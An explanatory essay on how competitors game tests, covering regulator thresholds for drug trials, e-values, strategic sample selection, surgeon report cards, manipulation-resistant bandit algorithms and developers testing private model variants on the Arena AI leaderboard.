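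An ordinary p-value threshold is also a contract of this kind. If a trial costs $10 million and the firm may earn $1 billion when the p-value is below 1%, and nothing otherwise, then the e-value is 100 with probability 0.01 and zero the rest of the time if the drug doesn't work. Bates and colleagues show that a firm does best with such an all-or-nothing contract if it knows how well its drug works and the most it could earn. For the same trial, a firm that could earn $1 billion chooses a threshold of 1%, while one that could earn $200 million chooses 5%. The regulator doesn't need to know the size of the market, because the firm with the larger market could also choose 5%, but its earnings would then be capped at $200 million.

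They also prove that only these menus give the regulator the best result in the worst case. If a menu makes even one kind of ineffective product profitable, enough firms with that product could enter to outweigh any benefit from effective products.

The regulator needs to know what the trial costs. If it believes a $5 million trial cost $10 million, a firm with a useless drug can gain $5 million on average. The regulator also has to be able to limit profits, which the FDA does not do.

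### How well the FDA's rules deter useless drugs

Bates and colleagues estimate what a firm would gain by testing a placebo under three simplified versions of the FDA's rules, if the Phase III trials cost $50 million in total.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | Gain if approval is worth $1 billion | Gain if it is worth $10 billion | Gain if it is worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
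| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | $13 million |
| One trial with stronger evidence | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | $450 million |
| At least one success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | $444 million | $4.9 billion |

The FDA usually requires two successful trials, which deters companies from testing useless drugs unless the drugs could earn at least $80 billion. But the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one.

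These figures probably overstate the temptation. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with weak evidence, patients may sue, and the firm may lose its reputation. Firms also seldom know for certain that a drug is useless. But they have many abandoned candidates that probably don't work, and a loose threshold could make some of those worth a trial.

Tetenov's model also covers firms that are unsure of their product's quality. Under some assumptions about the data and the firm's profits, a threshold equal to the cost ratio still makes the trial unprofitable for any firm whose own beliefs imply that the trial would harm the regulator on average.

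### When firms choose the size of the trial

Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, let firms choose how many patients to test and let drugs differ in how well they work. They define a *critical threshold*, at which a firm whose drug is exactly as good as the existing treatment would be indifferent between entering and staying out. Such a drug passes with a probability equal to the threshold, however many patients the firm tests. The firm would therefore run the smallest trial allowed, and the critical threshold is

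$$\hat\alpha = \frac{\text{fixed costs} + \text{cost of the smallest trial}}{\text{revenue if approved}}.$$

The critical threshold is again Tetenov's ratio. Below it, firms with worse drugs stay out, so there are no wrong approvals to prevent. Tightening the test further only reduces the number of effective drugs approved, so the best threshold is never below the critical one. Above the critical threshold, the regulator must accept some wrong approvals to get more right ones.

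A regulator that looks only at the drugs firms submit could misjudge the effect of changing its threshold. Loosening a strict threshold leads firms to submit drugs that are only slightly better than existing ones, and many of those fail. The failure rate among effective drugs in trials can therefore rise even though a larger share of all effective drugs wins approval.

Hossain and colleagues estimated critical thresholds from public data on three groups of drugs. The median fixed costs were $648 million for cancer drugs, $141 million for heart drugs and $886 million for vaccines, and each trial participant cost between about $50,000 and $136,000. They found that the common 5% threshold is close to the critical one for drugs with roughly the median revenue in each group. For a cancer drug with $5 billion in revenue, the critical threshold is between 10% and 20%, so a 5% threshold would keep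 out some effective drugs without keeping out any additional ineffective ones.

However, the fixed costs include research and development, which a firm has mostly paid for by the time it decides whether to run the final trial. If only $50 million of costs remain, the critical threshold for a drug with $5 billion in revenue is about 1%. A regulator could therefore safely use the looser threshold only if firms knew before they developed a drug that it wouldn't work.

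*A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus) applies the same reasoning to trials that test several hypotheses. If adding a hypothesis costs the firm nothing, the regulator should tighten the threshold for each one, because every addition gives the firm another chance to pass. If costs rise in proportion to the number of hypotheses, no correction is necessary.

### Menus for firms with different beliefs

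A firm that is fairly confident in its drug deserves an easier test than one hoping for luck, but both will say they are confident. *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (Shi, Wainwright and Bates, 2025) shows how a regulator can tell them apart by charging more for an easier test.

Suppose the regulator wants at most a quarter of approved drugs to be useless. Trial results follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and an effective drug raises the mean from 0 to 1. If a firm believes its drug is useless with probability 0.8, the right p-value threshold is 0.4%, and an effective drug passes it 5% of the time. If another firm puts that probability at 0.5, the right threshold is about 18%, and an effective drug passes it 53% of the time.

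Suppose approval is worth $100 million to either firm. The regulator could charge $1.3 million for the strict test and $30 million for the easy one, including the cost of the trial.

| Firm's belief that its drug is useless | Average gain from the strict test | Average gain from the easy test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | about $0 | −$5.4 million |
| 0.5 | $1.4 million | $5.2 million |

A regulator can offer a menu of tests designed so that each firm chooses the one meant for it. Shi and colleagues prove that such a menu can match the accuracy of a regulator who knew every firm's beliefs. If the regulator controls thresholds, fees and rewards, it can do this at almost no extra cost over a single test.

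Usually, though, the market determines the reward. The regulator can then still charge for easier tests, but there is a limit to how easy they can be. If an effective drug raises the mean by 2 instead of 1, such a menu can't include a threshold above about 16%, and that limit is too strict for the most confident firms. The regulator also has to know how often an effective drug would pass each test. And a small firm with a promising drug may not have $30 million. The model leaves out this problem by assuming that firms care only about their average gain.

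### Trials that adapt as results arrive

If a firm can watch the results come in, it can stop when they happen to look good, and a contract that is safe for a fixed number of patients may no longer be safe. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, solve this with *e-processes*. An e-process is a running measure of evidence that is an e-value whenever the firm stops, even if the firm uses the results so far to decide when. The number that is multiplied by 1.2 or 0.8 after each patient is an example. Chugg and colleagues prove that, if the firm gets its whole reward at the end, a contract deters ineffective products under every stopping rule exactly when the reward divided by the entry cost is an e-process.

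A regulator may also want to let a firm start selling before the trial ends. It can't take back what the firm has already earned, so the reward must not fall when the evidence gets weaker. Chugg and colleagues suggest rewarding the firm when the evidence first reaches set milestones. If the drug is useless, an e-process has at most a $1/a$ probability of ever reaching a level $a$. With a $10 million trial, the regulator could therefore let the firm earn $50 million when the e-process reaches 10 and another $500 million when it reaches 100. Each reward is worth at most $5 million on average to a firm with a useless drug, so together they don't exceed the cost of the trial.

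The firm can also choose how much each patient's result changes the evidence, for example by using factors of 1.4 and 0.6 instead of 1.2 and 0.8. With a 70% success rate against a baseline of 50%, factors of 1.4 and 0.6 make the evidence grow fastest on average. In simulations of this case, a firm using them earned at least 98% of the best possible reward if it was willing to wait, but as little as 63% if it valued its reward 10% less with each further observation.

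The guarantee assumes that the firm pays the full entry cost at the start. If it could stop after ten patients and save most of the money, a reward that was safe for a $10 million trial might make a useless drug profitable to test.

### Effective products with small markets

The main objection to strict thresholds is that they also deter good products. In the example with a $10 million trial, an effective drug passes a 5% threshold with probability 0.8, so it is worth testing if approval would bring in more than $12.5 million. If the regulator tightens the threshold to 0.5% and the trial stays the same size, the drug passes with probability about 0.46 (assuming normally distributed results). It is then worth testing only if approval would bring in more than about $22 million. Drugs for rare diseases and cheap drugs with thin margins are the most likely to go untested.

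But a small market also makes testing a useless drug less tempting. If approval is worth $20 million, any threshold below 50% keeps useless drugs out of a $10 million trial. The regulator can therefore be lenient with small markets and strict with large ones, and the menu of e-values does this automatically. Tetenov adds that a regulator tied to a conventional threshold can change the costs and rewards instead. The US Orphan Drug Act is meant to do this for rare diseases by making trials cheaper and approval more valuable. Such subsidies also make useless drugs more attractive, but in a small market those drugs are usually far from profitable at a 5% threshold.

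Hossain and colleagues are more willing to loosen the threshold for everyone. They argue that an ineffective drug would rarely earn blockbuster revenue, because the market and later monitoring would expose it. That may be true, but patients would already have taken the drug by then.

Tetenov also concedes that keeping out every bad product is too strict for a regulator with a reasonable estimate of what firms might propose. Letting in a few slightly harmful products does little damage and gives all the good ones a better chance of approval. That estimate is hard to get because the products that existing tests deter firms from proposing never appear in the data.

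In a contest between two agencies, a threshold for the winner would also help. If the contract is worth $1 million to an agency and the test costs it $50,000, it will enter whenever its chance of winning is above 5%. A bad agency has a far better chance than that against an equally bad rival. Before hiring the winner, the company could also require it to clearly outsell the company's current campaign, by a margin that an agency no better than the current campaign would reach less than 5% of the time.

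### Choosing the subjects

A competitor that does enter may be able to influence who takes part, which can distort the result even if the experimenter assigns treatments at random. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in slides for *Strategic Sample Selection*, cite a finding by Schulz and colleagues that trials can overstate a treatment's effect by as much as 41% if they don't properly conceal the next assignment. Some trials randomise patients in short runs, for example so that two of every four get the new drug. If the first two in a run got it, the next two can't. A doctor who has worked this out can wait for two patients who are likely to do badly and enrol them next.

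*Strategic sample selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that selection by competitors doesn't always make a test less informative if the experimenter knows about it. The paper compares randomly chosen results with the same number of results that somebody has picked as the highest from a larger group.

Suppose patients' results are normally distributed around a drug's true average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the experimenter sees only one result. If the firm shows the best of ten, that result is 15.4 points too high on average. But the best of ten varies less than a single random result, with a standard deviation of 5.9 points. An experimenter who knows the firm picked the best of ten can subtract 15.4 and get a more accurate estimate than a random patient's result would give.

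Selection does harm with other distributions. If results have an exponential distribution above some minimum, so they have a long upper tail, the best of ten results varies more than a randomly chosen one. Its standard deviation is 12.4 points instead of 10, and subtracting the average exaggeration can't remove the extra noise.

In general, whether selection helps or harms depends on the *reverse hazard rate*, the density of results at a given value divided by the probability of a result below it. If a treatment simply shifts all results up or down, selection helps when the logarithm of this rate is concave (bends downwards), as for the normal distribution, and harms when the logarithm is convex, as for the exponential distribution. If the logarithm is a straight line, choosing the best of ten shifts the result but doesn't change its spread.

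The benefit depends on the experimenter knowing how the firm chose the patient. If results are normally distributed and the experimenter mistakes the best of ten patients for a random one, the estimate is on average 15.4 points too high. Even an experimenter who suspects this may do worse than with a random patient. If the firm is equally likely to have shown a random patient or the best of ten, the best correction is to subtract 7.7 points, which leaves an error with a standard deviation of 11.2 points, compared with 10 for a patient known to be random.

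People may also be bad at making such corrections. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports a laboratory experiment in which some participants played researchers who could manipulate the sample and others played evaluators who decided whether to approve. The researchers behaved as the theory predicts, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly, and researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample. An experimenter who can prevent selection should therefore usually do so rather than rely on correcting for it.

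### Surgeons and hospitals with public death rates

New York and Pennsylvania provided evidence from outside the laboratory when they began publishing the death rates of heart bypass patients. Supporters hoped these report cards would help patients find good surgeons and give hospitals a reason to improve. Sceptics feared surgeons would turn away very ill patients to protect their scores.

Surgeons can lower their death rates by turning away the sickest patients, even if more patients die as a result. Suppose 100 patients need surgery. Ninety of them each have a 2% risk of dying after the operation, and the other ten, who are severely ill, each have a 15% risk. A surgeon who operates on everyone can expect 3.3 deaths, a rate of 3.3%. Operating only on the ninety lowers the surgeon's rate to 2%. But if the severely ill patients each have a 25% risk of dying without surgery, the expected number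 of deaths among all 100 rises to 4.3.

Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2002), in *Is More Information Better?*, looked for this behaviour in national data on older patients covered by Medicare, the US public insurance programme. A fall in death rates after surgery could mean either better surgery or healthier patients, so they studied everyone at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had an operation, and compared changes in the two states with changes elsewhere.

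Dranove and colleagues found that the report cards led hospitals and surgeons to be selective about which patients they treated, but also matched patients to hospitals better. On balance, patients used more medical resources and had worse health outcomes, and the sicker ones suffered most. According to a University of Bristol summary, hospitals also performed fewer bypass operations on severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards didn't cover. Dranove's team concluded that the report cards had made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run, but did not rule out that better matching or better surgery would eventually outweigh the harm.

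It is also hard to tell whether surgeons chose their patients or patients chose their hospitals. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores on health care quality report cards* (2012) points out that both happen at the same time and that public scores influence both. If the scores stayed private, researchers could separate the two more easily, but surgeons would have less reason to select patients. The article reports that later work by Chen and Meinecke also found both selection and quality improvements when scores are public.

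Experimenters can adjust scores for how ill the patients were, which gives surgeons less reason to turn away patients whose illness shows in the records. But a surgeon who examines a patient may notice risks that aren't in the records, and can still turn that patient away.

### What random assignment can and can't fix

If the experimenter assigns patients at random after the surgeons have agreed to take part, no surgeon can expect an easier group than another. This works only if nobody can predict the next assignment. The experimenter also has to count every assigned patient, whether or not the surgeon operates, which statisticians call an *intention-to-treat* analysis. In the example, a surgeon who refused the ten severely ill patients would then have a death rate of 4.3% instead of 3.3%, so refusing them would no longer help.

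Random assignment within a group doesn't make the group representative. Suppose agency 1 sells 3 items per customer to students and 1 to everyone else, while agency 2 sells 2 to all customers. If a quarter of the company's customers are students, agency 1 would sell 1.5 per customer overall and agency 2 would sell 2. But if agency 1 persuades the company to run the test at a university, agency 1 will sell 3 per customer to agency 2's 2, however carefully the company randomises the students. A firm that pays for its own trial can often choose the hospitals and patients in the same way. To prevent this, the experimenter has to draw subjects from the people the winner will eventually serve, or at least include enough people from each important group to weight the results correctly.

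Random assignment also does not affect who enters. A firm with a useless drug still has a 5% chance of approval in a perfectly randomised trial with a 5% significance threshold, and whether it enters depends on what the trial costs and what approval is worth.

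## What if good results earn more trials?

Random assignment gives both agencies a fair sample of customers, but it also sends half of them to the worse agency until the test ends. If the agencies would earn the company 10 and 8 per customer, splitting 10,000 customers evenly earns it 10,000 less than sending everyone to the better one. In an *adaptive experiment*, the experimenter checks the results along the way and sends more of the next customers to whichever agency is doing well. Good early results then bring a competitor more customers, which gives it a new reason to manipulate them.

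### The bandit problem

Researchers model such experiments as a *multi-armed bandit*, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler faces several machines, or *arms*, with unknown average payouts, and chooses one to pull in each of $T$ *rounds*. A gambler who tries a neglected arm may learn that it is the best, but gives up a pull of the arm that looks best now. In the marketing case, the arms are the agencies and each round is one customer.

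The usual measure of success is *regret*, the difference between what the best single arm would have paid in total and what the gambler collected:

$$\text{regret} = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{i,t} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} v_{I_t,t},$$

where $v_{i,t}$ is the payout of arm $i$ in round $t$ and $I_t$ is the arm the gambler chose. An algorithm has low regret if its regret grows more slowly than $T$, so that the loss per round shrinks towards zero. Three algorithms are standard when each arm's payouts come from a fixed distribution:

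- *UCB* (upper confidence bound) adds a margin to each arm's average so far and picks the highest total. The margin shrinks as an arm gets more trials, so neglected arms get another chance.
- *ε-greedy* usually picks the arm with the best average and occasionally picks one at random.
- *Thompson sampling* draws a plausible value for each arm, given its results so far, and picks the highest.

Their regret grows only with the logarithm of $T$. Other algorithms, such as EXP3, keep regret to roughly $\sqrt{T}$ even if an adversary chooses the payouts, but this guarantee can completely fail to protect against self-interested agencies.

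### Zero regret and zero revenue

*Multi-armed Bandit Problems with Strategic Arms* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) studies a model in which each arm decides how much of its payout to pass on. If an agency earns $v$ from a customer and passes on $w$, the company gets $w$ and the agency keeps $v - w$. The company sees only $w$. The same model describes contractors whose costs are hidden, or sellers who decide how large a discount to offer.

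Suppose agency 1 earns 1 from every customer, agency 2 earns 0.8, and the company uses EXP3. If they compete, agency 1 passes on slightly more than 0.8 and gets almost all the customers. It keeps about 0.2 per round, and agency 2 gets nothing. If neither passes on anything, EXP3 sends each of them about half the customers, so agency 1 earns about 0.5 per round and agency 2 about 0.4. Both agencies earn more than they would by competing, and the company gets nothing.

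The company's regret is also zero, because regret compares what the company received with what a single agency passed on, and neither agency passed on anything. So the company can be guaranteed low regret and still receive no revenue.

Collusion is easiest if the agencies can see each other's payments. Each passes on nothing until the other pays something, and then passes on everything for the rest of the test. An agency that breaks the agreement then has to pay nearly as much as its rival to keep getting customers, so it gains little. Braverman and colleagues show that the agencies can collude even if they see only who gets each customer. The agency that has had fewer customers passes on a tiny amount when it is also less likely to get the next one. A low-regret algorithm has to respond to this small advantage, which keeps their shares of customers even. If one agency still falls far behind,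 it starts passing on everything.

Braverman and colleagues prove that, with two agencies, every algorithm with low regret against an adversary allows an approximate equilibrium of this kind. The company's total revenue then grows at most like $\sqrt{T\delta}$, where $\delta$ is the algorithm's regret bound. When $\delta$ is close to $\sqrt{T}$, that is roughly $T^{3/4}$, so revenue per customer approaches zero as the test gets longer.

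With more competitors, an even split works only if the best two are close. If ten agencies share the customers evenly, one that earns 1 per customer gets 0.1 per round. It would do better to outbid a rival that earns 0.8 and keep 0.2. The theorem also doesn't settle whether the same algorithms have other equilibria in which the company earns a reasonable amount.

### A second-price auction for customers

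To prevent collusion, Braverman and colleagues replace continual learning with a short auction. It gives every competitor a dominant strategy and runs as follows.

1. Each agency gets one customer. The amount $w_i$ it passes on counts as its report of its average profit, and it may pass on more than it earned.
2. The company tells the agency with the highest report what the second-highest report was. That agency then gets nearly all the customers, as long as it passes on exactly this amount for each. If it ever pays a different amount, the company stops using it. If it never does, it gets one free customer, whose profit it keeps.
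3. Each of the other agencies gets one free customer.
4. Every agency gets a further $u + \log w_i$ free customers on average, where $u$ is a constant large enough to keep this number positive for truthful agencies.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. As with the random price in selective trials, a bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so bidding its true value is a dominant strategy. The second step works the same way, with customers as the goods for sale.

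But the first payment also costs the agency money, so the auction alone would tempt a sure loser to report zero. The last step corrects this. An agency with average profit $\mu$ that reports $w$ pays $w$ and gains $\mu \log w$ from the extra customers, and

$$\mu \log w - w$$

is highest at $w = \mu$. This is the logarithmic scoring rule, one of the proper scoring rules used for forecasts, with customers as the reward. It costs the company very little. In the example, the last step gives agency 1 about 1.2 free customers on average and agency 2 one.

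The company receives about 0.8, the second-best agency's average, for almost every customer. Braverman and colleagues prove that no mechanism with dominant strategies can guarantee the second-best average plus any fixed fraction of the gap between that and the best agency's average. If a mechanism charged the best agency more, that agency could imitate a slightly weaker one.

The mechanism assumes that agencies know their own averages. If they don't, the company can first give them about $T^{2/3}$ free customers to learn from (10,000 out of a million), but truthfulness is then only approximately a dominant strategy. The company also does all its learning at the start, so it can't respond if an agency later gets better or worse.

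The rule against any lapse is also fragile. *Robust Performance Incentivizing Algorithms for Multi-Armed Bandits with Strategic Agents* (Esmaeili, Shin and Slivkins, 2023) analyses a similar mechanism in which every competitor is honest but slips with a small constant probability each time. An agency that slips with one customer in 1,000 would lose its place after about 1,000 customers on average. Over a long test, the company's revenue per customer almost certainly goes to zero.

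### When competitors can't pay more than they earned

An agency that makes no sale to its first customer may have no money to pass on, however well it sells on average. *Strategic Multi-Armed Bandit Problems Under Debt-Free Reporting* (Ben Yahmed, Calauzènes and Perchet, 2025) therefore requires that no competitor pass on more than it has just earned. For example, a shop can hide a sale from the company but can't invent one.

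Under this restriction, the approach of Braverman and colleagues needs a longer trial period and larger rewards for honesty, which cost the company on the order of $T^{2/3}$. Ben Yahmed and colleagues reduce this cost by dropping weak competitors as soon as there is enough evidence against them. The remaining competitors take turns until one is clearly ahead. The winner gets the rest of the customers if its average payment stays high enough. The company pays cash bonuses at the end.

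A competitor that hides its earnings now risks early elimination, so smaller bonuses are enough to keep it honest. The winner gets back whatever it paid above the second-best average. Each loser gets about $16 \log T$ divided by the gap between its average and the winner's. With a million customers and averages of 1 and 0.8, the winner's bonus is about 200,000 and the loser's is about 1,100.

Passing on everything is then a dominant strategy at every stage. Measured against the second-best average, and with the bonuses counted as a cost, the company's regret is at most of order

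$$\sum_{i \ge 2} \frac{\log T}{\mu_1 - \mu_i} + \sum_{i \ge 3} \frac{\log T}{\mu_2 - \mu_i},$$

where $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots$ are the averages. If the gaps are very small, the bound is $\sqrt{nT\log T}$ for $n$ competitors. This requires a company that can pay money, commits to its rules in advance, and can end the test if the winner stops paying.

### Faked results wear off

Many competitors don't keep any of the results and just want more customers. In *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019) give the example of restaurants that offer discounts to get better ratings, so that a website recommends them more often. In their model, competitor $i$ can alter its own results by a total of at most $B_i$ over the test.

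Such manipulation has a limited effect because the algorithm keeps averaging. Suppose the best competitor's true average is 10, and a weaker one's is 8, but the weaker one can add 100 in total to its results. After 50 trials, the fake 100 raises its average by 2, just enough to close the gap, and every further trial dilutes it. By then the experimenter has lost 2 in each of the 50 trials, or about as much as the competitor faked.

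Feng and colleagues prove that UCB, ε-greedy and Thompson sampling all have regret of order

$$\max\{B,\; n\log T\},$$

where $B$ is the total that all competitors except the best can fake. Under UCB, a competitor's dominant strategy is to use its whole budget in its first trial. No better bound is possible for UCB even if every competitor plays this way. In simulations with averages of 5, 8 and 10 over 10,000 rounds, regret rose in proportion to the budget, and Thompson sampling did better than the other two.

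The result protects the experimenter only if $B$ is small compared with $T$. An agency that can fake a little for every customer has a budget that grows with the test, which makes the bound useless. Feng and colleagues also assume that nobody can lower the best competitor's results. Earlier work without that assumption found that an attacker with a budget of order $\log T$ could make UCB and ε-greedy choose badly in a constant share of rounds. A competitor that takes credit for its rival's sales, as Criteo accused SteelHouse of doing, would be far more dangerous than one that only inflates its own sales.

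### Working hard until the money is safe

Better results can also be real but require effort. In Esmaeili and colleagues' model, a competitor's payoff rises by 1 for each customer it gets and falls with any effort it makes to improve the result. The competitor can also save effort by delivering less than usual.

Full effort is never a dominant strategy here under a low-regret algorithm. An agency that could deliver 1 against a rival whose limit is 0.8 does better by delivering just over 0.8. But if at least two competitors can reach the top level and everyone knows that level, UCB and ε-greedy have an equilibrium in which those competitors all deliver it, because any that delivers less loses nearly all its customers. With enough such competitors, there is no worse equilibrium. Four are enough if they would deliver 0.6 on average without effort and 1 with full effort.

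When nobody knows the top level, Esmaeili and colleagues add a second-price stage before the bandit algorithm, which secures about the second-highest level in equilibrium. If competitors behave unpredictably, UCB and ε-greedy still give the experimenter at least about the average of the best honest competitor, meaning one that never delivers less than its usual result.

Algorithms that explore for a while and then settle on a winner lack this protection, because a competitor can work hard during the exploration and ease off once it has won. The marketing contest works this way, with two weeks of exploration followed by a one-year contract. The company could instead retain both agencies for the year and let UCB keep dividing the customers between them, so that an agency that eased off in March would lose customers in April.

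### Competitors who describe themselves

In a *contextual bandit*, the experimenter also knows something about each customer and tries to pick the competitor that suits them best. To do this, the experimenter may have to rely on the competitors' own descriptions. A restaurant might claim to serve a certain cuisine so that a delivery platform shows it to more people.

*COBRA* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tests such claims without payments. For each competitor, the algorithm uses everybody else's results to estimate how customers respond to the described features. It then cautiously estimates what the competitor should have earned if its descriptions were true. If this exceeds a generous estimate of what the competitor actually earned, the algorithm permanently removes that competitor.

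If everyone is truthful, regret is of order $d\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, where $d$ is the number of features. If competitors exaggerate, the bound becomes

$$C d\sqrt{T} + \sqrt{nT},$$

where $C$ measures how much less certain the estimates become without the tested competitor's own data. This second bound needs a further assumption, that the algorithm's optimistic estimates stay at or above the true value of the claimed features, even though exaggerated claims distort those estimates. Under these and some further conditions, truthfulness is an approximate equilibrium, which is weaker than a dominant strategy.

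The method also requires that the same features have the same value whoever offers them, that competitors don't collude, and that rivals provide enough data for comparison. Verma and colleagues show how it can fail without such data. In their example, one competitor is worth 1/2, and the other is worth 1/4 but claims to be worth 1. The algorithm always chooses the second, so it never gets the data from the first that it needs to detect the lie, and it loses 1/4 in every round.

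*MESHA* (Li and Zhong, 2026) comes closer to a contest because its competitors care only about being named the best. In its example, a platform interviews job applicants who may have falsified their profiles. The platform narrows the field in stages, dividing each stage's interviews equally among the remaining applicants. With eight applicants and 240 interviews, each applicant gets 10 interviews in the first stage, the remaining four get 20 each in the second, and the last two get 40 each in the third. After each stage, the platform also removes anyone whose profile doesn't fit their interview results.

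The equal division is important because standard algorithms for this problem use the reported profiles to decide whom to interview. Li and Zhong show that weak applicants can then coordinate their profiles so that the best applicant gets no interviews. In any equilibrium with equal division, the probability of choosing someone much worse than the best applicant falls exponentially with the number of interviews.

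### If an agency has nothing to withhold

In the original marketing contest, the company counts the purchases itself and the agencies keep none of the revenue, so the collusion that Braverman and colleagues describe would serve no purpose. If the agencies care only about how many customers they get, one can gain only at the other's expense, and the better agency has no reason to accept half the customers.

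Collusion becomes attractive again if good work is expensive and the company pays a fixed fee per customer, since both agencies could then save money by running cheap campaigns. Esmaeili and colleagues avoid this by assuming that competitors can't see how many customers the others get. This assumption is plausible on a large labour platform, but with only two agencies, one that knows it received 300 of the first 1,000 customers can work out that the other received 700.

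The second-price mechanisms are less useful here because they reward honesty with free customers or money, and neither matters to an agency that wants only the contract. The argument about faked results is more useful because it depends on averaging and also applies to an ordinary test. If an agency can fake 100 purchases in total, the fakes raise its average purchases per customer by 1 over 100 customers but by only 0.01 over 10,000.

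Li and Zhong's competitors have the right goal for the contest, but they can falsify only their descriptions, while an agency can change what it delivers, for example by choosing a riskier campaign. Dropping the loser early makes a riskier campaign more attractive, because it is more likely to beat a stronger rival when each agency has had only a few customers. A company that wants to drop agencies along the way should therefore first give each one enough customers that a lucky start is unlikely to decide the contest.

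## What if a competitor can enter many versions?

An agency with one entry has one chance of a lucky result, but an agency that enters the contest under several names has several. Suppose five agencies are equally good, so each wins with probability 1/5. If one of them enters five copies of its campaign and the others enter one each, it has five of the nine entries. In general, one of $n$ equally good competitors that enters $k$ copies wins with probability

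$$\frac{k}{k+n-1}.$$

Here the probability rises from 20% to 56%, although the agency would deliver exactly the same campaign as before.

The winning score also overstates how good the entry is, just as the best result among ten patients overstates a drug's effect. If ten entries are equally good and their scores are normally distributed, the highest score is about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. A risky campaign can also produce a high score. An agency with a single entry is left with a low score if the gamble fails, but failures don't hurt an agency with many entries because only its best score counts.

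### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

The best-documented case is Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. The competitors are the companies and labs that develop the models. According to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper that introduced the site, a user asks a question, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

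The ranking matters to developers because consumers and investors treat it as a credible sign of quality, as Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*. It has also made Arena a large business. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue.

Arena calculates the ranking with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which gives each AI model $j$ a quality $R_j$. Users prefer model $i$ to model $j$ with probability

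$$\frac{e^{R_i}}{e^{R_i}+e^{R_j}}.$$

Arena gives each model a quality score, choosing the scores that make the observed votes most probable, and converts the scores into points. A model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them. If every pair of models gets the same number of votes, ranking models by points gives the same order as ranking them by wins. Otherwise, the points also take into account the strength of each model's opponents.

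Unequal numbers of votes can still distort rankings. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes research in which Bradley-Terry rankings were accurate only when models had similar numbers of comparisons. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the site has reweighted votes since July 2025 to correct for such differences.

Small errors matter because the leading models are close. When Hays and colleagues wrote, the first-ranked model won only 58% of votes against the 20th, a lead of about 56 rating points. A few points of luck could move a model up several places.

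### The private tests before Llama 4

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers had tested many private variants of a model on Arena before choosing one to publish. The other scores stayed secret. To identify the variants' developers, the researchers collected battles between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them.

"The Leaderboard Illusion" attributed 27 variants to Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google. Another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for images brought Meta's total to 43. The paper found none from academic labs. Some attributions may be wrong, because models sometimes misidentify their maker, and in a different three months another company might have been preparing a big release. The counts are therefore better evidence that companies test many variants than of which company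 tests the most.

Meta's public entry raised a separate problem because voters were judging one version of Llama 4 Maverick while the public got another. The company in the marketing contest faces the same danger. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the downloadable version.

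Singh and several co-authors work at Cohere, a developer that competes on Arena, and they used Cohere's models to test how much a developer gains from extra entries. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling Arena. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

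They also simulated the gain from choosing the best of many variants. They report a gain of about 100 points for ten variants in their summary, but about 50 points for 20 variants in the main text. These figures can't both be right, since more variants should produce a larger gain.

The paper's other findings concern how Arena treated different developers:

- **Data.** Google and OpenAI received an estimated 19.2% and 20.4% of all the data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Developers can train on such data, and in one experiment this improved results on Arena-style questions but not on a general knowledge test.
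- **Exposure.** On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles. The highest figure for the small developer Reka was 3.3%.
- **Removals.** Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, but officially listed only 47 as retired.

Removing a model can change the order of those that remain. Singh and colleagues simulated four models and two kinds of task, with the second kind becoming more common over time. When they removed one model halfway through, its opponents kept their wins and losses against it but couldn't face it later, when the second kind of task was more common. The final ranking differed from the one with all four models present throughout. If removals leave two groups of models with no battles between them, the votes can't show how the groups compare.

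### How much of the gain is luck?

Arena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that the 100-point gain came from drawing scores from a normal distribution with an arbitrary spread, and that its own simulation gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. (The May 2025 version of the paper describes simulated battles scored with the Bradley-Terry model.)

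A rough calculation supports Arena on the size of the effect. A model evenly matched with its opponents wins half its votes on average, and over 1,000 votes its win rate has a standard deviation of 1.6 percentage points. Near 50%, each percentage point is worth about 7 points on Arena's scale, so luck gives the score a standard deviation of about 11 points. The table shows how much a developer gains on average by picking the best score from several identical models.

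| Identical models tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points |

Ten identical models could produce a gain of 100 points only if each received fewer than 30 votes, so a gain that large must come mostly from real differences between the variants.

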